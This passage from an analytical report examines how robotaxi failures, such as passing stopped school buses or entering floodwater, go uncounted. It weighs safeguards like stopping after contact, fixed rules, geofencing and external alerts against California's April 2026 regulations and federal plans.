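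The counts can also miss collisions that the car doesn't detect. A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which the order defines broadly enough to include news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. But if the car detects no impact and nobody complains, the company has no notice and files nothing. Silent failures are more likely than other crashes to go unreported for this reason.

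NHTSA says it also considers incidents without a crash and can investigate them, as it did with the school buses, but it can do this only for incidents it hears about.

### Twenty recordings, an unknown number of violations

A camera on a school bus can record a violation that no crash report would include, but not every bus necessarily has one. If the cameras are spread evenly across a district's buses, the total is easy to estimate:

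estimated violations = recorded violations / share of buses with cameras

Suppose a district has recorded 20 violations by robotaxis.

| Share of buses with cameras | Estimated violations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 25% | 80 |
| 10% | 200 |

The same 20 recordings could mean 20 violations if every bus has a camera, or 200 if only a tenth do. With so few cameras, chance alone widens that second estimate to between about 120 and 310.

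Real districts would also have to allow for recordings that nobody reviews. If half the buses have cameras and staff log four out of five of the violations on film, the district's list contains 40% of the total, so 20 entries imply 50 violations. Dividing by the share of buses with cameras can also exaggerate the total, because a district that can afford only a few cameras may well put them on the routes where drivers most often break the law.

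Similar arithmetic helps with Waymo's statement, which Bot Mutiny repeats, that it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. Let p be the chance that a violation leads to a citation, and N the number of violations. If each is independent, then:

P(no citations) = (1 − p)^N

If one violation in five leads to a citation, 20 violations would produce none only about 1% of the time, so Waymo's statement would be strong evidence that there were fewer than 20. If only one in 50 does, 20 violations would produce no citations about 67% of the time, and the statement would be weak evidence. Waymo's first known event drew no citation, which shows little more than that some violations go uncited.

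Comparing two incomplete lists of failures can help estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose Waymo's monitoring finds 15 violations in a city, the school district's cameras record 20, and 10 are on both lists. The cameras caught 10 of Waymo's 15, or two thirds. If they also caught two thirds of all violations, the total is 30. The lists contain 25 separate incidents, so about five are missing from both. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

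This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. But a violation that is obvious on the bus's camera is probably also easy to find in the car's data, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Section 6 describes the same correlation problem in software monitors. Even a low estimate would be more informative than what is public now, since nobody has published the two kinds of list side by side.

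Failures around school buses are also among the easier ones to count, because some buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass them illegally. Gates, alleyways and flooded roads mostly have nothing equivalent, so the counts of failures there are probably less complete.

### Twelve times fewer injuries

Waymo usually replies that its cars are much safer overall than human drivers. When it announced the school bus recall, it said in a statement carried by techyes that they have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Cruise's leaders had made a similar argument against grounding their fleet.

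The argument against grounding the fleet is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers injure one pedestrian every million miles. They would injure four people over the four million miles that Waymo's fleet now drives each week. At one-twelfth that rate, Waymo's cars would injure one person every three weeks. Grounding the fleet would therefore cause more than three extra injuries a week if average human drivers took over all those trips, and a school bus defect would have to be very dangerous to justify that.

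But the same example shows that a particular defect can be hard to detect from the average. Over a year, human drivers would injure 208 pedestrians and Waymo's cars about 17. If the school bus defect caused one more injury, the total would rise to 18, and Waymo could still claim more than eleven times fewer injuries than human drivers. None of the incidents in the recall involved a collision, so the cars could have passed ten times as many buses without changing the injury statistics.

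Austin's school district asked Waymo only to pause its fleet while students travel to and from school. Waymo's overall safety record is a much weaker argument against that restriction than against a full shutdown, because few trips would go back to human drivers.

A more relevant comparison would be with how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, as several apparently did on East Oltorf Street. Waymo's Safety Board looked at rates of human violations before deciding on the recall, but Waymo left those rates out of its recall report.

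Raw totals would be misleading in any case. Suppose human drivers in a city illegally pass 10,000 stopped buses in a year and robotaxis pass 20. If the humans encountered two million stopped buses and the robotaxis 2,000, the humans broke the law in 0.5% of encounters and the robotaxis in 1%. A fair comparison needs the number of encounters, which Waymo could probably extract from its cars' data. For human drivers, somebody would have to count the cars that stopped as well as those that didn't.

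People also disagree about whether to judge the fleet as one driver or as thousands. Twelve school bus citations in seven weeks would be alarming for one person, but across the 3,067 vehicles in the recall, they come to one for every 256 cars. Treating the fleet as thousands of cars is better for measuring harm, which depends on the number of violations for the distance driven. But because every car has the same software, the fleet is closer to a single driver for the purpose of predicting the next violation.

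A good average doesn't excuse a repeated error. Human drivers illegally pass school buses for many unrelated reasons, such as distraction, impatience or not knowing the law, so no single fix would stop them all. When a fleet repeats an error because of one defect, the company can remove that defect from every car with one update. That is much easier than anything a traffic department can do, so the company has less excuse for leaving the defect in place.

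NHTSA seems to be moving towards judging driverless cars by how they handle specific situations as well as by their average performance. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them, and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If those competencies include stopping for school buses, a car that drives past one while children are boarding would fail, even if it injures few people elsewhere.

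## Safeguards that do not rely on the car noticing

Companies and regulators can also guard against errors that the car never detects. The safeguards below still need some information, but that information is usually easier to get right than the judgement that failed. After a crash, for example, a car can detect that it has hit something much more easily than it can work out where the person it hit is lying.

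The table shows which incidents each safeguard would probably have prevented. The last row covers only people who watch live.

| Safeguard | Cruise drag | Poles, gates, chains | Towed pickup | Floodwater | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying still after contact | Yes | No | Perhaps the second collision | No | No | No |
| Fixed rules | No | No | No | Yes | If the car recognised the signals | If the car recognised the closure |
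| Barring risky conditions | No | No | No | If forecast | During school runs | Yes |
| Marking obstacles in the map | No | Poles, and some gates | No | No | No | No |
| Alerts from outside | No | No | Perhaps the second collision | If someone reported it first | If the car missed the signals | If planned |
| Human review without a request | No | No | No | Unlikely | If the reviewer was right | Unlikely |

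### Staying still after contact

One safeguard is a rule that a car stops after touching anything, and its software blocks further movement until a human has looked and released it. The rule applies whether the software registers the impact at the front or the side, and whether it classifies the object as a person or a dustbin. The Cruise car would have stayed where it first stopped, even though its software had the pedestrian's position wrong.

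Releasing a car after a crash needs a strict test. Koopman argues that nobody should move the car until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath it. Cruise's remote staff reportedly classed the crash as minor, so they might have released the car if someone had asked them only how serious it was. They would have had to find the pedestrian first if the test had required her location.

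The rule doesn't prevent a first impact, so it wouldn't have stopped the collisions with the Phoenix pole or any of the gates. It also fails if the car doesn't register the contact, which might happen with a light brush against a chain. It could have helped with the towed pickup if the person reviewing the first collision had warned the second car.

The cost is blocked traffic, which is possible to estimate roughly. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that June, companies had reported 927 driverless-car crashes to NHTSA in the previous 12 months. If every one had led to a two-minute wait:

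927 crashes × 2 minutes ≈ 31 hours of waiting a year, across the country

By comparison, the 1,593 long stops that Waymo's cars made during San Francisco's power cut totaled at least 53 hours in a single day. The 31-hour estimate leaves out contacts too slight to report and pothole jolts that the software mistakes for contacts. Even if there were ten of those for every reported crash, the total would be about 340 hours a year, or less than an hour a day across all the country's robotaxis.

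The rule is harder to defend on a freeway, where a stationary car can cause a second, worse crash, or on a railway crossing. Designers could make exceptions for those places, but these should depend on the type of road, which the car can get from its map, and not on the software's interpretation of the crash.

### Rules that no other goal can outweigh

A fixed rule removes some paths before the planner compares costs, so no penalty can outweigh it:

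chosen path = the cheapest path that breaks no fixed rule

A fixed rule against passing a loading school bus would apply regardless of the software's estimate of how likely the car is to be in someone's way. Waymo's remedy gave staying stopped priority only over moving out of other vehicles' way, while a fixed rule would give it priority over every goal, including any that a later update introduces.

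The rule also needs to keep applying when the car loses sight of what triggered it. A car that has stopped for a bus should stay there until its software detects that the lights are off and the arm has folded. The same principle would help when something blocks a car's view of a police officer it has obeyed.

A rule against entering water that might be too deep would have stopped the San Antonio car, because its software had already flagged the water. But a fixed rule can't help if the software doesn't recognise the situation, as with the cars that drove past the ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Fixed rules must also bind remote staff, or an agent's wrong answer could still send a car past a bus, as one did in Austin on 12 January 2026.

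Fixed rules can fail in many situations that their designers didn't foresee, such as when a school bus breaks down with its stop arm out or an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* allows for such situations by requiring a company to certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety of the vehicle's occupants and/or others". This exception is sensible if a car has to cross a solid line to avoid a child, but the software decides when it applies, so a misjudgement can trigger it as easily as a real emergency can.

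When a car is stuck behind a broken-down bus, a timer is probably the better safeguard. After waiting three minutes, the car contacts a human, even if its software's confidence is high. Three minutes is far too long when an ambulance needs to get past, but the car can often pull towards the kerb without passing the bus. Conflicts between the fixed rules are manageable if there are few rules. Five rules make only ten pairs, which engineers can check one by one.

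### Keeping cars away from known trouble

A company can also stop its cars from driving where or when they are likely to fail:

expected failures = miles driven in the condition × failures per mile

Restricting where or when the cars drive reduces failures by reducing miles driven, rather than by lowering the failure rate per mile as a software repair does. It works even if nobody yet knows why the cars fail. Waymo's interim flood restrictions consisted of weather controls and map changes, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA.

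Someone has to predict the condition, though, and one of Waymo's cars in Atlanta encountered a flood before officials issued any alert. The company also has to know when to lift the restriction. Waymo told NHTSA that after cars entered closed lanes in Phoenix in April 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures. The Bay Area incidents happened a month later, so either the restriction never covered that area or Waymo lifted it too early.

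The main drawback of restrictions is lost service. If school buses run for two hours each morning and two each afternoon on weekdays, pausing robotaxis during those hours takes up 20 of the week's 168 hours, or 12%, though those hours are busy. Restrictions can also move the risk elsewhere, as when a freeway ban sends trips onto city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

Marking obstacles in the map is a more precise version of the same idea. After the Phoenix pole crash, Waymo added hard road edges beside poles in its map. The work began on the day of the crash and took two weeks, according to the recall report published by NHTSA.

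Gates are harder to map because they open and close. A map could mark each gate as closed unless the car detects that it is open. A car that failed to detect the gate would then stop, whereas now it might drive into the bars. However, the car would sometimes wait needlessly at an open gate because a parked van hid it from view.

A map can't include a towed pickup or a person lying in the road, and it goes out of date when a city puts up a new pole. If a company builds its maps with the perception software its cars use, a pole that the software underrates may also be missing from the map. The software gave the Phoenix pole a low score and the map had no hard edge there, but Waymo did not say whether the two had the same cause.

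### Alerts from outside the car

The switch that turns on a school bus's red lights could also transmit the bus's position to nearby cars. A car would then miss an active bus only if its own sensors and the alert both failed. If the failures are independent:

P(car misses the bus) = P(sensors miss it) × P(alert fails)

If the sensors miss one active bus in 100 and the alert fails one time in ten, the car misses one bus in 1,000, assuming the two failures are independent. That assumption is more reasonable here than for two monitors in the same car, because glare or a blocked view doesn't affect a transmitter on the bus.

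Such an alert might have stopped the Atlanta car that, by Waymo's account, couldn't see the lights or the stop sign. It would also have provided the information that the Austin car requested from its remote agent. It would not have prevented the incidents behind the recall, because those cars had already recognised the bus and drove on for another reason. Districts would have to pay for the equipment, mostly for the benefit of robotaxi companies. Many buses would lack it for years, so a car must never treat the absence of an alert as evidence that no bus is loading.

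Road authorities can supply similar data about planned closures, but it can become outdated when schedules change or crews move cones during the night. Waymo told NHTSA that it had got better at identifying planned closures as part of its June 2026 remedy, yet 11 more of its cars drove into closed lanes that autumn.

Since July 2026, California has required companies to act on one kind of outside alert. An emergency official can send a company a message marking out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A two-minute limit is too slow for a school bus, which may have driven off by then, but it works for a fire or a flood. The alert would have been well suited to the water on San Francisco's Oak Street in November 2026.

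### People who look without being asked

Remote staff could also watch some situations live, without waiting for the car to request help. Watching every car in Waymo's February 2026 fleet would take about 3,000 people on duty at once, but watching only the riskiest moments would take far fewer. If each car met two loading school buses on a school day and each stop lasted a minute, staff would have 100 hours of watching to do. Spread over four hours of school runs, that would take 25 people, about a third of the number of agents Waymo then had on duty.

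A person who connects while the car is waiting could stop it from driving on, but would usually be too late to prevent a collision with a pole or the Cruise drag, given the timings in section 5. People also get tired and make mistakes. If the car's own software decides when they watch, they won't see a bus that the software has missed. Choosing those times from the district's bus routes and schedules would avoid this.

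Reviewing recordings afterwards can't prevent the first failure, but it can reveal a pattern before the police do. If reviewers watch a share s of the drives and a failure has happened k times, then:

P(they see at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 school buses in a week, reviewers who watched a random 1% of all driving would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one violation. At 20 mph, 1% of the fleet's four million weekly miles is 2,000 hours of video. Reviewing 10% of the encounters with school buses instead would raise the chance to 88% and take much less work. Like live watching, this targeted review works only for situations that somebody has thought to list.

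### The cost of needless stops

Most of these safeguards make cars stop or stay stopped more often, and stopped robotaxis have already caused a lot of trouble in San Francisco. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority complained to the state about unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours. In August 2023, days after Cruise won approval to run its commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time, so it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. During the December 2025 power cut, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

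In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. In an interview carried by Claims Journal, he said that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

The objection is strong against cars that stop whenever their software is unsure. It is weaker against a car that stays still after hitting something, because that happens much less often. How long each stop lasts also matters as much as how many there are:

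blocked time = number of stops × average length of a stop

A company can shorten the stops by employing more staff. One caller waited 53 minutes during the power cut. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and be able to move a car as the officials direct, so a car waiting for release needn't hold up an ambulance for long. Crews may also want the car to stay put, as they did after the Cruise crash.

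Remote release will matter more if cars lose their manual controls. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars. The Austin police officer who drove a Waymo car out of an ambulance's way could not have done so if it had lacked pedals or a steering wheel.

Rear-end collisions are also a concern, mainly with monitors that brake at the first sign of doubt. These collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022, and NHTSA investigated Cruise after hard braking led to several. A car that stays put after a crash or beside a bus has already stopped, so it doesn't have to brake again.

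Abuse is a harder problem. If any contact stops a car until a human releases it, anyone can stop it by slapping the bonnet. In 2023 activists disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. An agent could usually release the car within seconds, but those seconds would matter to a passenger trying to get away from someone outside. Ignoring light contacts would solve this, but the car might then also ignore hitting a small child.

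### California's rules of April 2026

California adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026, a year after publishing the first formal draft. The California DMV calls them the most comprehensive in the nation (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

A company applying for a permit must now describe its safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond and how long the data takes to reach them. This could give the DMV some of the information that companies have kept from the public, though companies can still redact confidential parts of the public version. But the regulations don't say which situations must trigger a request.

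Remote assistants must have training and a driving licence, and they must be able to stop a car in its path and keep it there. The California DMV applies the same requirements to commercial services. The definition of a remote assistant includes someone who alerts the car that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, so staff may step in unprompted, but the regulations don't require anyone to watch for situations where they should.

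The regulations also do not require a car to stay still after contact. The safety case must describe how the company responds to a crash, and the company must explain how its cars reach a minimal risk condition, but that could still include pulling over. Companies must keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, but the regulations set no minimum for the period afterwards, when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

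Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The notice has no set penalty, and according to the State Assembly's briefing, it is unclear what the DMV will do with one.

Many of these provisions apply even if the car hasn't recognised an error, though some would achieve little:

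| California provision | Does it apply if the car recognises no error? |
|---|---|
| Safety case that describes help triggers | Yes, but it sets no minimum |
| Constant monitoring of the car's status and data link | Yes, but both may look normal |
| Remote staff able to stop the car | Only useful if someone is watching |
| System designed to obey traffic law | Yes |
| Emergency areas that cars must leave or avoid | Yes |
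| Police notices | Yes, if an officer sees the violation |
| DMV questions about outside reports | Yes |
| Limits on where, when or how many cars may drive | Yes, once the DMV has evidence |
| Monthly reports of system failures | Probably not |
| Monthly reports of stranded cars | Only if the car also gets stuck |

The provision on outside reports may be the most useful for silent failures. The DMV can question a company after a credible report from another agency, the public or a public website, and can ask it to identify every incident of the same type. One passer-by's video could lead to a search of the whole fleet's records. The power to limit a permit without suspending it is also new, and allows measures like the November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving.

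The change to failure reports is less helpful. Companies used to report every time a test driver or the system switched off automated driving for safety reasons. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included many precautionary interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance stops the system from driving reliably. This should remove many of the precautionary interventions, but it could also leave out silent failures that a test driver catches. If a test driver brakes because the car is about to pass a school bus, and every component is working as built, the company might decide that there was no malfunction to report.

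### Federal plans

The federal government has mostly announced plans so far. NHTSA held a session on remote assistance at a March 2026 meeting, and Morrison promised guidance on minimum performance standards, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The agency's planned tests of driving behaviour are at an earlier stage. The Office of Management and Budget lists them as a "prerule", with a first formal request for comments scheduled for October 2026.

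*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill, introduced in Congress after NHTSA's warning about emergency scenes, that would require hotlines, geofencing and enforceable performance standards. In June 2026, Inside Global Tech (2026) considered the path to a comprehensive federal law uncertain.

Federal driving tests could catch errors that a car doesn't detect, because an examiner would judge what the car did rather than what its software reported. How well the tests worked would depend largely on how often companies had to repeat them. Waymo's school bus defect arrived in a software update to cars already carrying passengers, so a test the fleet had passed a year earlier would not have revealed it.
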